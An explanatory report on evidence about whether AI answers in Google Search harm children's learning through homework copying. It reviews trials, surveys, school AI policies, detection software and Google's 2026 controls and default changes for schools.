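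The other two studies found no benefit to learning. At the Technical University of Munich, programming students who used either ChatGPT or a tutor that guided them did better on an exercise than students who had neither, but learned no more. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Telling students to use AI responsibly may not be enough to help them learn.

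Even AI support built for a course can raise homework scores without raising exam scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which 75 of 153 students, chosen at random, got an AI chatbot and homework feedback earlier than the rest. Their homework scores rose by 2.56 points. On the next midterm, which students took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others averaged 71.52, a difference that could be due to chance.

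A teacher who saw only the homework would have concluded that the tool was working.

### Trials in which AI helped

The study by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes that lists those six experiments also reports its own, which is the best recent evidence against the view that AI simply harms learning. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the lab sessions could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a short test without AI and came back about a week later for another test and essay.

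Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than students without it on the first test, and 0.21 higher a week later. On the later test, the difference was 3.9 percentage points, and students without AI averaged 50%.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* separates students by how they used ChatGPT. Most users asked it to explain things, and their advantage over students without AI largely lasted. About 9% had it write the essay for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later scored slightly below.

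This is what the Institute would predict. But 9% of the users in this experiment is probably about seven people. They also chose to use AI that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

The setup also made copying less attractive than it is at home. Students knew a test was coming and earned money for doing well on it. The session had a fixed length, and they spent about as long on the task with AI as without. At home, a seventh grader who gets a finished worksheet from AI Mode can stop working and do something else.

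Google's own research is more encouraging about younger students, though the AI it tested was meant to guide them. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 math classes used it in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.258 SD compared with classes that had normal lessons (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

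Guided Learning could fill in a worksheet on request, but these students rarely used it that way. About 5% of the conversations were mainly about getting answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages. Teachers had set the goals and written opening questions, and students worked in pairs in a classroom. Google stresses that the teachers were as essential as the software. Students who were already good at math gained the most, which is a concern if the aim is to help those who fall behind.

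An earlier trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools supervised the AI even more closely. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the math platform Eedi, human tutors read every message from Google's LearnLM before students saw it, a check that AI Mode doesn't have. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with no changes or a tiny edit, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor.

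AI tutors have also done well with adults. In an undergraduate physics course at Harvard, students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active class session. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. These AI tutors were all designed to teach, whereas AI Mode does what the user asks.

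### AI against ordinary search

Without AI Mode, students would still have Google's ordinary search results, so the fairest comparison is between AI answers and a page of links. No trial appears to have made that comparison with AI Overviews or AI Mode.

Three trials in the review by Contractor and Reyes compare ChatGPT with something close to ordinary search:

| Students | Task | Compared with | Effect of ChatGPT on a later test without AI |
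|---|---|---|---|
| 110 medical students in China | A week of reviewing orthopedics | Conventional internet resources | +0.40 SD |
| 70 dental students in Cyprus | An assignment on radiation biology | Conventional literature search | +0.52 SD |
| 572 university students in Britain | A short lesson in Esperanto, then practice | Web browsing | +0.04 SD |

The last result is indistinguishable from zero, although the heaviest copiers in that study scored below the average of the students who only browsed. Nothing in the table suggests that students learn less when they get information from a chatbot instead of a search engine. That is somewhat reassuring for a student who uses AI Mode to look up the Crusades, but less relevant to a sheet of equations, because with ordinary search the student would have had to do most of the solving.

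### What the averages hide

Supporters of AI in schools can point to meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one average, and nearly all of these averages are positive.

*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which its researchers update as new trials on math learning appear, estimates a gain of 0.50 SD (plausible range 0.00 to 0.72) after adjusting for possible bias toward publishing positive results. Its main estimate has fallen slightly since the previous version. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a smaller effect, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD depending on which study the researchers left out.

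Contractor and Reyes used stricter criteria, including only randomized trials with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI, and a test that students took without AI. The last requirement matters because a student who still has the chatbot during the test will do better. Fourteen trials qualified, with an average effect of 0.19 SD.

Only five of the fourteen involved school-age students:

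| Trial | Students | What the AI did | Effect on a later test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, math | 839 high school students | Answered on request | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, math | Same trial, third group | Gave hints | −0.01 SD |
| China, physics | 349 tenth graders | Gave feedback and hints on homework | +0.03 to +0.21 SD, none significant |
| Nigeria, English | 759 secondary school students | Helped with practice, guided by teachers | +0.24 SD |
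| Sierra Leone, math | 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 | Guided Learning in class | +0.26 SD |
| Programming in Python | 69 learners aged 10 to 17 | Wrote code on request | −0.05 SD at once, +0.41 SD a week later |

A parent can't judge what AI Mode does from the overall average of 0.19 SD, because that average combines results from tutors that withhold answers and chatbots that supply them. Each trial enters the average once, so the two Turkish groups become a single figure of about −0.06 SD, in which the harm from giving answers nearly disappears.

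*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a larger review, tested whether the effect differed by length of study, type of task or AI model. It found no statistically significant differences, so it doesn't show which uses help learning and which harm it. The differences may be small, or the studies' designs may vary too much to reveal them.

### Homework in a Chinese county

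Almost all of these trials took place in a classroom or lab, where someone was watching. *The 50 Percent Problem* points out that homework is harder to study because researchers can't easily see what children do at home or connect it to their school results.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. The students submitted their homework on a digital platform that recorded how long each assignment took, and they took closed-book exams every month. In June 2025, about 80% said they used generative AI and reported when they had started.

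The researchers compared each student's results before and after the student started using AI, with students who never used it as a comparison group. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Within six months, exam scores had fallen by 20%.

About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI and still got high scores. Strömberg and colleagues infer that these students had AI do the work. This group accounts for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as nonusers did about as well on exams.

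This study comes closest to the situation the Institute worries about. Teenagers chose their own chatbots and used them unsupervised, and the researchers measured what they knew months later. *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* contrasts this use of chatbots with the carefully designed educational tools that the World Bank and others usually evaluate.

The study is also observational. Students chose whether to start using AI, and a student who was losing interest in school might start just as their grades began to slip. The researchers answer that users and nonusers had nearly identical scores beforehand, and that students without AI almost never had a drop of more than 20% in six months. These are good answers, but they can't rule out every other cause. The start dates also came from students' memories, and the researchers classified students as copiers or workers by how they behaved after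 starting.

The effect is surprisingly large. A fall of 20% equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD) in this study, while a typical educational program tested in a randomized trial changes scores by about 0.1 SD. Part of the gap arises because averaging a student's marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread, and the researchers say the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure. That would still be very large, and data from one county shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

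Strömberg and colleagues report declines of 18% and 24% on high-stakes entrance exams, but these are for students who had used AI for at least two years, and few students in the county had started that early. Among all AI users who took the exams in June 2025, the average loss was about 7%. The loss on monthly exams also seems to be shrinking. Five months of AI use lowered students' results by about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

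*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found similar evidence in millions of interactions with a commercial math platform, including nearly three years of data from after ChatGPT's release. It concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on math problems and what they learned from them. This study wasn't an experiment either, but relied on differences in how easily students could use AI on a problem and in whether anyone was supervising them.

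### From these studies to AI Mode

The first two steps of the Institute's argument, that practice builds skill and that students who copy answers miss the practice, hold up reasonably well if read narrowly. The third step infers from finished answers how AI Mode affects a child's learning, and that inference has several gaps.

The largest uncertainty is what children do with the answers, which the Institute's test couldn't show. Most users in China apparently copied them, while most at Middlebury asked for explanations. A 12-year-old with a worksheet due in the morning probably has more in common with the Chinese students than with paid undergraduates who expect a test, but nobody has measured how many children using AI Mode copy and how many ask for explanations.

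Hardly any of the trials included children as young as 11. The students in Sierra Leone were at least 13. The programming trial did include children that young, and its AI wrote code on request, much as AI Mode completes a worksheet. Over ten sessions, the children with the AI produced far better work than the others. When they then worked without it, they did about as well as the others. The trial had only 69 learners spread over ages 10 to 17, so it could easily have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

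*An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a review of AI in primary school math, describes one study in which a ChatGPT-based system improved children's work on word problems, but treats it as too little evidence to generalize from. The review also predicts that younger children may be less likely to question a chatbot's output, and therefore more vulnerable, because their awareness of their own thinking is still developing.

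AI Mode could be more harmful than the Chinese results imply because it is easier to use. Exam scores in China declined gradually, and Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed months to learn how to hand homework to a general chatbot. In Turkey, where the problem was already loaded into the chatbot, the loss appeared within a 90-minute class. A student who photographs a worksheet for AI Mode is closer to the situation in Turkey.

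Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish experiment, told FutureEd that students use AI "as an answer machine". If he is right, the harm comes more from students' habits than from any one product.

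## Is it cheating, how common is it, and what did educators say?

A student who copies worksheet answers from AI Mode and hands them in as their own work is cheating under practically any school's rules. Other uses are harder to judge. Checking finished problems against AI Mode's answers breaks the rules in some districts but probably not in others, and few districts seem to have considered AI answers in Search when they wrote their policies.

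Whether a student has cheated depends on what the teacher allowed for that assignment, how much of the work is the student's own, and whether the student disclosed the help. Disclosure isn't always enough, because a student who writes "AI Mode wrote this" under an essay has been honest but still hasn't done the assignment.

### What school rules cover

Some districts ban AI unless a teacher permits it. Dysart Unified School District, in Arizona, labels assignments with traffic-light colors, and every assignment is "Red Light by default". Any use of AI on a red-light assignment, such as an essay or math homework, counts as academic dishonesty. Students who aren't sure have to ask their teacher first.

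Another district has a similar rule in *Student Use of AI Tools* (2026), a policy it revised two days before the Institute published its finding. Students may not use AI "unless the staff member has given express permission", and permission for one assignment doesn't carry over to the next. The maximum penalty is expulsion.

Other districts object to AI only when it replaces the student's effort. Two Wisconsin school boards ban "using artificial intelligence platforms in place of one's own work" in their policies, *Academic Honesty* (2023) and *Academic Honesty* (2024), both revised in 2026. Dublin City Schools, in Ohio, focuses instead on honesty and prohibits students from presenting AI's results as their own unless they were specifically allowed to use AI.

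The table gives a plausible reading of the first two kinds of rule for a student who hasn't asked permission.

| What the student does | Rule against any AI use | Rule against AI "in place of one's own work" |
|---|---|---|
| Copies AI Mode's answers | Violation | Violation |
| Hands in AI Mode's essay and says so | Violation | Probably a violation |
| Solves the problems, then checks them in AI Mode | Violation | Probably allowed |
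| Looks up a fact and reads the AI Overview that appears | Unclear | Probably allowed |

The last row is unclear because none of these rules mentions AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Student Use of AI Tools* has the broadest definition, covering machine-based resources that use algorithms, among other methods, to "answer questions" and "collect information". An AI Overview fits that description, but so do ordinary search results. Read literally, the policy would require a student to get permission before googling the date of a battle, though presumably no teacher enforces it that way.

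A ban on using AI also assumes that students choose to use it, but an AI Overview appears in search results before they have made that choice. It would be unfair to punish a student for seeing the overview, but fair to punish one for pasting it into an essay. A student who reads it and then writes a paragraph from memory falls somewhere in between, though doing the same with an encyclopedia would be ordinary research.

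Students in the Dysart district may use only AI tools that the district has licensed. Its list has Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant, but not AI Mode. So even when a teacher allows AI, a student could break the rules by asking AI Mode a question that would be fine in the Gemini app, although both use Gemini models.

Districts disagree on how students should disclose AI help. *Student Use of AI Tools* requires students to credit AI as they would a book. Dysart tells students never to cite AI as a source, but to be ready to explain to the teacher how they used it.

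Teachers could settle most of this with a sentence on the assignment sheet, for example that students may use Google to find sources but may not open AI Mode or copy from the AI answer.

### How many students use AI for schoolwork

The best recent figures come from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which the Youth AI Safety Institute released in August. NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 between April 30 and May 14, just before the Institute began testing Google Search. Seventy percent said they used AI for schoolwork, with a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. About a third came from an opt-in web panel rather than a random sample, and NORC weighted their answers to reduce bias.

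NORC then asked the 665 teenagers who used AI for schoolwork how they used it. They could choose more than one answer.

| Use of AI for schoolwork | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Get an answer, then fix or improve it | 35% |
| Get an answer, then rewrite it to sound like me | 31% |
| Get an answer and use it as it is | 25% |
| **Any of these** | **63%** |
| Get ideas or work out how to start | 45% |
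| Check a finished answer | 43% |
| Get feedback on a first attempt | 40% |
| **Any of these** | **77%** |

The two totals add up to 140%, so at least 40% of teenagers who use AI must both take answers from it and use it to check their own work.

The 25% who use answers unchanged, a little over one in six of all teenagers, are closest to the behavior the Institute worries about. But this isn't a cheating rate, because NORC didn't ask how often students did this or whether their teachers had allowed it. A student who once copied a definition of photosynthesis counts the same as one who copies a worksheet every night. The 31% who rewrite answers to sound like themselves may include more deliberate cheats, since students have little reason to disguise help that a teacher has approved.

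Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 54% of teenagers having used chatbots for help with schoolwork. This includes 10% who used them for all or most of their schoolwork and 44% who used them for some or a little. Part of the gap between 54% and 70% is probably because Pew asked about chatbots, while NORC asked about AI tools of any kind. In NORC's survey, 41% of the AI users used reading or writing assistants such as Grammarly.

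Neither survey gives a figure for AI Mode. The closest is NORC's question about what teenagers do first when they are stuck. 12% said they search the internet with an AI summary available, 10% go to an AI app, and 65% try to work it out themselves or ask a teacher, parent or friend. The question covers only the first step, so a student who starts by trying alone may still use AI Mode later.

Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own. Yet 66% said AI helped them understand the work and not just finish it faster. These are opinions about their own learning, and the Turkish students overestimated what they had learned, which is a reason to be cautious about both the positive and negative answers. The title of Common Sense Media's press release, *Teens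 Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), is stronger than the survey can support, since NORC didn't test anyone's thinking.

Many students also don't know what their school allows. In the NORC survey, 35% of teenagers didn't know or didn't understand the rules on AI, and 9% thought their school had none. 23% said their school banned AI, and 33% said they could use it and understood the rules. Only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and shouldn't use AI.

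That last figure looks low beside the 2026 SSRS survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, in which three-quarters said their school had discussed what they could use AI for. But a school can announce its rules at an assembly without any teacher going over them in class. Among teachers, only 34% said their school or district had consistent policies in this area, according to a finding by the research organization RAND, reported in an article republished by the California research center PACE.

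### What students say and what they do

All of these figures depend on what teenagers reported in a survey. In Fowler's *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, the Institute's head of public engagement argues that the figures "likely undercount what's happening". That is plausible, because students may not want to admit to copying, and some may not think of an AI Overview as AI. But Fowler doesn't offer evidence for it.

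Direct observations are scarce. The Markup (2025) describes a high school English teacher in Los Angeles whose struggling students suddenly started getting A's. The teacher suspected cheating but couldn't work out how they did it until a student demonstrated Google Lens. The story describes real students using a Google tool, but only in one teacher's classes and on tests rather than homework.

Some teachers can monitor what students do on school computers during class. *Forget Chat GPT* (St. John, 2025) describes a ninth-grade teacher whose monitoring caught a student looking up the slang word "gyatt" while the class was typing final drafts of an essay. This kind of monitoring wouldn't show a student photographing a worksheet with a phone at home.

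The Chinese homework study by Strömberg and colleagues suggests much more copying than the American surveys do, but the researchers inferred copying from how quickly students finished. Nobody appears to have measured how many American students hand in AI-written homework unchanged.

### Reactions to the July finding

John B. King Jr., a former US secretary of education, had the harshest reaction. "It's a disaster for student learning," King told Fowler, calling homework a chance for students to practice and extend their thinking. If Google's AI does all of it, King said, they aren't learning. The Institute showed that AI Mode would do the homework, but it didn't show that students let it. King also isn't a neutral judge, since the press release from Common Sense Media (2026) identifies him as a member of the Institute's board of advisors.

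Torney, who leads the Institute's evaluations, was more measured, telling Klein that AI can be a powerful support for learning, but that a tool that does the work and is available on any connected device makes it "really hard to support kids in making responsible choices". Torney advised teachers to have students run the same prompt repeatedly and compare the answers. Common Sense Media recommended that elementary schools keep children off Google for research and have them use databases that school librarians have vetted instead.

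Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, is the most prominent critic without an evident tie to the Institute. According to Grabenstein, he welcomed the report's acknowledgment that "these are not risks that we can realistically ask teachers to mitigate" and said that technology companies have to fix them. Until then, he said, educators "probably need to turn a bunch of this off". That was hard to do with Google's search engine, which had no setting to turn off its AI.

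The point about teachers fits some of the findings better than others. A teacher can't intervene when a child types something suicidal into a search box at midnight. Teachers have more options with homework, such as having students write essays in class, though they may not have the time.

Reich also believes that many fewer teachers now have students search Google, but acknowledged not having surveyed them broadly. *A Guide to AI in Schools* (2025), from Reich's MIT Teaching Systems Lab, does draw on the experiences of more than 100 students and teachers.

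The California School Boards Association reported the finding in *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search details concerns*. The article repeats the Institute's warning that students can send any assignment through an "AI shortcut", but adds no evidence or judgment of its own. Its list of the Institute's recommendations omits the proposal to redirect homework requests toward learning support. The article shows that the finding reached school boards, but it isn't evidence that they had formed a view on it.

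No teachers' union appears to have commented on the 180 assignments. Union leaders have talked more about AI in general:

- Michael Mulgrew, president of New York City's teachers' union, called AI "a very dangerous thing" and wanted schools to avoid new products until somebody had vetted them, according to Taitt, in *No AI until high school*.
- Leah Van Dassor, president of the teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, was more open to it. In May, Van Dassor told Education Week that AI that made the job easier would be "awesome", provided that people still made the important decisions through critical thinking.
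- In November, American education unions attacked Google's plan to make schools accept AI if they wanted to keep Search, as reported in Education International's *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026). Their complaint was about who decides, more than about homework.

Some educators are friendlier to AI answers. Paul Beckermann devoted an episode of a podcast for teachers to AI Mode (*Using AI Mode Within Google Search*) and described the back-and-forth with chatbots as intuitive and easy to learn. To show what an AI Overview can do, Beckermann suggested asking for examples of Robert Frost's use of imagery. A teacher might see that as a quick way to find poems worth reading, but the request is also very close to an essay question.

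Kordeliski, the school librarians' president, takes a position between the two, telling K-12 Dive that "AI can save you time" but that students still have to check where an overview got its information. That advice works for research but is less helpful to a student with ten equations to solve, who has no sources to check.

Google acknowledged the complaint when it announced its November changes for schools. "We know there's concern about students using AI to shortcut schoolwork," the company wrote in a statement quoted in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026). Google said the new step-by-step guidance would cover AI Mode as well as AI Overviews.

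### Common Sense Media's own advice on chatbots

Common Sense Media's July 2026 criticism of Google for a chatbot that does schoolwork is mostly compatible with its 2025 position, which accepted that teenagers could use chatbots for schoolwork on their own. A teenager can do that by asking for an explanation, a practice quiz or feedback on a draft, whereas the Institute objected to the chatbot producing finished work that a student could hand in. Its testers also got such work using the account of an 11-year-old, who was too young for the 2025 advice to apply.

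Common Sense Media still accepts Search as a homework tool. Its *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* advises parents to discuss using Search "the right way" and to explain that letting AI do the work limits learning and "can have academic consequences".

This is in some tension with the Institute's earlier advice, which relied on teenagers' restraint, since a general chatbot that could help with an essay in 2025 could usually write it too. The Institute now wants Google to build that restraint into the product. It has also become more wary of ordinary help. In *Teens in the AI Era*, Common Sense Media warns that even using AI to brainstorm could weaken students' ability to start difficult tasks and think flexibly, though it concedes that this needs more research.

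The same document cautions against blanket bans, partly because of students with disabilities. Among teenagers with a formal support plan at school, 44% had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without a plan.

### How teachers are changing assignments

Teachers were worried about cheating well before July 2026. In a survey described in Fortune (2026), academic dishonesty and plagiarism were the most common concerns about AI among 303 educators and other school staff in Wisconsin and 132 elsewhere. The sample wasn't nationally representative.

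For many teachers, the simplest response is to move the work into the classroom. Casey Cuny, a California English teacher with 23 years' experience, has students do most of their writing in class. "Anything you send home, you have to assume is being AI'ed," he said in a story carried by the radio station Rock 102. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* similarly limits Edia, an AI math tool the city is piloting in high schools, to "in-class practice only, never homework".

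But class time is limited, and an essay that needs a week of reading won't fit into 45 minutes. Students can also still use Google in class if they work on laptops, as the Los Angeles teacher discovered. Having them write on paper solves that problem, but it leaves teachers with a lot of handwriting to read.

Some teachers instead ask students to write every draft in one Google Doc, then check the version history to see how the essay developed. An essay that appears all at once is suspicious. But a student can read AI Mode's essay on a phone and type it into the document by hand, which leaves a more convincing history.

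A short conversation is harder to fake. A student who solved 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5 should be able to explain where the 12 came from. But five minutes each for 150 students would take 12.5 hours per assignment, so most teachers could question only a few students each time. Nervous students may also explain their own work badly.

Teachers can also reduce what students gain from copying by making homework a smaller part of the grade. If a student scores 60 on exams and 95 on AI-written homework, the final grade is 70.5 when homework counts for 30% and 63.5 when it counts for 10%. But some students will stop doing homework that hardly counts, and they will miss the practice just as those who copy do.

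No trial appears to have tested which of these changes reduces copying or whether students learn more as a result.

### AI-detection software

Detection software uses patterns such as how predictable each word is to estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text, so it doesn't work on a sheet of correct math answers.

Published error rates for AI detectors on essays vary widely. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it six months later. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, has said that it wrongly flags less than 1% of human writing and may miss around 15% of AI writing. In a 2023 study at Stanford University, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, but almost none by American eighth graders. These figures are several years old, and both chatbots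 and detectors have changed since.

Small differences in these rates matter in a school. Suppose a teacher collects 150 essays, of which AI wrote 30. A detector with the error rates of OpenAI's would flag about 8 of the AI essays and 11 of the honest ones, so most of the students it flagged would be innocent. A detector that missed 15% of AI essays and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would flag about 25 AI essays and one honest one. Over ten such assignments, it would still wrongly flag about 12 honest essays.

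According to a summary on the blog mguhlin, an earlier Common Sense Media report found that Black students were more than twice as likely as their white or Latino classmates to be falsely flagged for using AI.

Detectors could also miss many of the students who most deserve to be caught, because teenagers who rewrite AI's answers to sound like themselves remove some of the patterns the software looks for.

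With error rates like these, a flagged essay justifies at most asking the student how they wrote it and looking at their drafts, and a teacher could do both without the software.

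## Can schools and parents switch the AI answers off?

As of early December 2026, Google had no setting that let parents or schools remove the AI answers from Search while keeping the ordinary results. Some school districts have blocked the answers with other companies' software. Google plans to let schools turn Search off for students in 2027, but that would remove the ordinary results too.

How widely the homework finding applies depends on whether schools can remove the AI answers. A district can ban AI Mode in its honesty policy, but students can ignore the ban. If the district blocks ChatGPT on its laptops, students can still use the chatbot in Google Search to complete their worksheets.

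Even a perfect switch for school accounts would solve only part of the problem, because more children use AI on their own devices than on school ones. Controlling those devices is mostly up to parents.

### What each control does

Google has several controls that sound as though they might help. This is what they did in 2026:

| Control | Who uses it | Effect on AI answers in Search | What else disappears |
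|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Search in Family Link | Parent | Removes them | All ordinary Google results |
| Turning off "Search and Assistant" | School administrator | AI Overviews stay, and AI Mode probably does too | Personal results and saved history |
| Choosing the "Web" filter | Student, after each search | Hides the AI Overview on that page | Everything except plain links |
| Typing "-ai" | Student, in each search | Hides the AI response for that search | Perhaps some pages that mention AI |
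| Turning off the Gemini app | Parent or school | None | The Gemini app |

Only the Family Link block keeps a child away from AI Mode, and it does so by removing the search engine. Teenagers can decline Family Link supervision from age 13, and parents can't use it to control school-managed accounts.

Turning off "Search and Assistant" only disconnects Search from the student's account, and the AI Overviews stay. Students lose some features that require signing in, such as a Google Scholar profile, according to Google's help page. The setting's name is the most misleading on the list, because an administrator might expect turning it off to disable Search, or at least its AI.

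The administrator can apply the setting to the whole organization or to one group, such as the elementary schools. The same page has an option to force SafeSearch on every query, but Google hasn't given schools a way to enforce a similar limit on AI.

The "Web" filter reduces the results page to links, but a student has to choose it after running the search, when the AI Overview may already have appeared. Adding "-ai" to the query works sooner, but Eng (2026), in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*, notes that it applies only to individual queries and that Google has no way to turn AI Overviews off permanently. Both methods can help a student who finds the summaries annoying, but they don't stop one who wants the answers to a worksheet, because students can choose not to use them.

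The switch for the Gemini app works, but a district that turns the app off still has AI Mode in Search, which runs on a Gemini model. Google says on its policy site that its AI education tools, such as Gemini for Education, give teachers and administrators "direct control over how, when, and where AI is used", which is a fair description of Gemini but not of Search.

### What districts blocked anyway

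Torney wrote in August that nobody could turn off the AI in Search, "not a parent, not an administrator, not a student". A K-12 Dive report from the same month seems to contradict this. Kordeliski, the school librarians' president, had been meeting colleagues around the country and found that many had blocked students from chatting with Google's AI on school devices.

Both can be right. Google had no switch for the AI answers, as its support staff also told the administrator on its forum. But a school controls its own laptops and network, so it can use filters and browser extensions to block pages that Google would otherwise show. eWeek's wording was more careful than Torney's: it wrote that families and schools lacked a "dedicated control" for disabling the answers while keeping conventional Search.

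Kordeliski's evidence is informal. She didn't say how many districts had done this or what software they used, and "many" of the librarians she meets could represent a small share of American schools.

It makes sense that districts would remove the chat first, because AI Mode opens on its own page, which a filter can block. An AI Overview appears within the ordinary results page, so software has to find the box and hide it without disturbing the links below, which is harder but evidently possible.

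For homework, blocking AI Mode matters more than blocking AI Overviews, because AI Mode can take in a whole worksheet at once. A student with only AI Overviews could still type in an equation and read the answer, but would have to enter each problem separately and could not ask for an essay and then have it rewritten in a ninth grader's voice.

Los Angeles has gone further, reportedly using a third-party app to block AI Overviews since it restricted students' use of AI in September, according to Merod. PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 27, refers more broadly to blocked AI features. The district, which enrolls about half a million students, made no formal announcement. Bridie Lee, a leader of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA, said the move surprised parents and students.

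It is unclear exactly when the block began or whether it covers AI Mode as well as AI Overviews. Still, if a district that large can remove AI Overviews and keep Google's links, the two can be separated on school devices.

Other districts may follow. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reported in December that software companies were competing to sell schools a workaround.

The main weakness of these products is that Google controls the page they try to edit. A filter written before Google's May 2026 redesign, for example, might have missed the "Ask Anything" box. Districts that buy a blocker will need the vendor to update it for every redesign, and someone on staff to notice when it fails.

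An extension that edits results pages can probably also read them, so a district should find out what the vendor does with students' searches. The block also covers only the school's equipment, so it doesn't affect students' own phones.

### The case against blocking Search

The simplest fix is to block Google's search engine altogether, which schools could have done in July without a new control from Google. Constantin reported that Common Sense Media recommended students stop using Google's AI-powered Search until schools could disable the AI.

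Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, an organization that works with schools on AI, thought blocking Google was unrealistic. "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" she asked. Students could still use another search engine, but teachers have built years of lessons around telling students to google something, and a sudden block would disrupt classes that have nothing to do with AI.

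David Monahan of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety, said that if Google wouldn't disable the AI features for students, "schools should stop using Google products altogether".

A school that dropped all Google products would lose much more than its search engine. Students write in Google Docs and hand in work through Google Classroom, and neither product completed the Institute's homework assignments. Monahan's proposal is far too broad as a way to stop students from copying answers. It makes more sense as a threat, since Google has more to lose from a district abandoning all its products than from one blocking Search. But the threat is only credible if the district could move its files, accounts and laptops elsewhere, and few could do so within a school year.

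### Gemini in Google Classroom, August 2026

A month after the Institute's assessment, Google changed a different default, which made many administrators trust the company less. Until August 2026, Gemini in Google Classroom was on only for students 18 and over. Google then opened it to students of all ages, through a new tab where they can make flashcards and practice quizzes, generate images, and ask for help with math and writing assignments.

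Education Week reported that the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, Google's research assistant. News coverage sometimes makes the change sound bigger. Meltzer, for example, credits Education Week but describes Google as turning Gemini on for "all students".

Those districts had agreed to some AI, but not necessarily to a chatbot beside every assignment. According to Torney, several administrators told The New York Times that they learned of the change only afterward. He adds that Google had announced a similar default for the start of the 2025 school year but didn't follow through.

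Administrators could reverse the August change, which they couldn't do with AI Mode. The complaint was that schools had to opt out rather than opt in, so a busy IT department that missed the notice would give its students the chatbot without deciding to.

On September 2, New York City and Los Angeles announced restrictions on students' use of AI. New York's is a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade. Seattle later tightened its rules.

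### What Google announced in November

On November 3, less than three months after the Classroom change, Google said it would reverse its defaults for schools. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement by Phillips, the head of Google's education business. Under the new defaults, Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be "entirely off" for K-12 students unless an administrator at their school enables them.

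*Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026), published in Education Week, calls the control an "on/off" switch for AI. That is accurate for Gemini, but in Search the switch controls the AI answers and the links together, so a school that won't accept AI answers gets no Google results. Its students will see a message that Search is unavailable, according to McNeal.

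*How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) explains that the rule applies to accounts that a school creates and manages. Schools that decline the AI keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive. The change doesn't cover family accounts, the kind the Institute tested.

The starting date is less certain. LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January. Other reports, including Rogelberg's *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (2026), give early 2027. Google promised to share specifics "in the coming months" so that schools would have time to prepare, but preparing would be difficult if the specifics came in the first week of January.

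### Did Google back down?

The first reports suggested harsher terms. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) said students would lose Search unless their school system also gave them AI tools. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) also said schools had to enable tools such as Notebook to keep it. On that reading, a district would have had to accept the Gemini chatbot to get ordinary search results.

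Within days, Google denied this on social media, saying the plan meant "more choice, not less" because administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search. Rogelberg treats the post as a clarification, while Eng says Google partially backtracked.

The passage Schwartz quotes lists the four products without making any of them a condition for another, so Google may have explained its policy badly rather than changed it. Either way, a school that keeps Search can refuse Gemini but not the AI inside Search.

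Schools that turn Search on will apparently have two versions to choose from. Ross attributes this to press reports and advises schools to confirm it before planning around it.

| School's decision | Ordinary Google results | AI in Search |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Search off | No | No |
| Turn on standard Search | Yes | AI Overviews and open-ended chat |
| Turn on Search with Guided Learning | Yes | Step-by-step help in place of open-ended chat |
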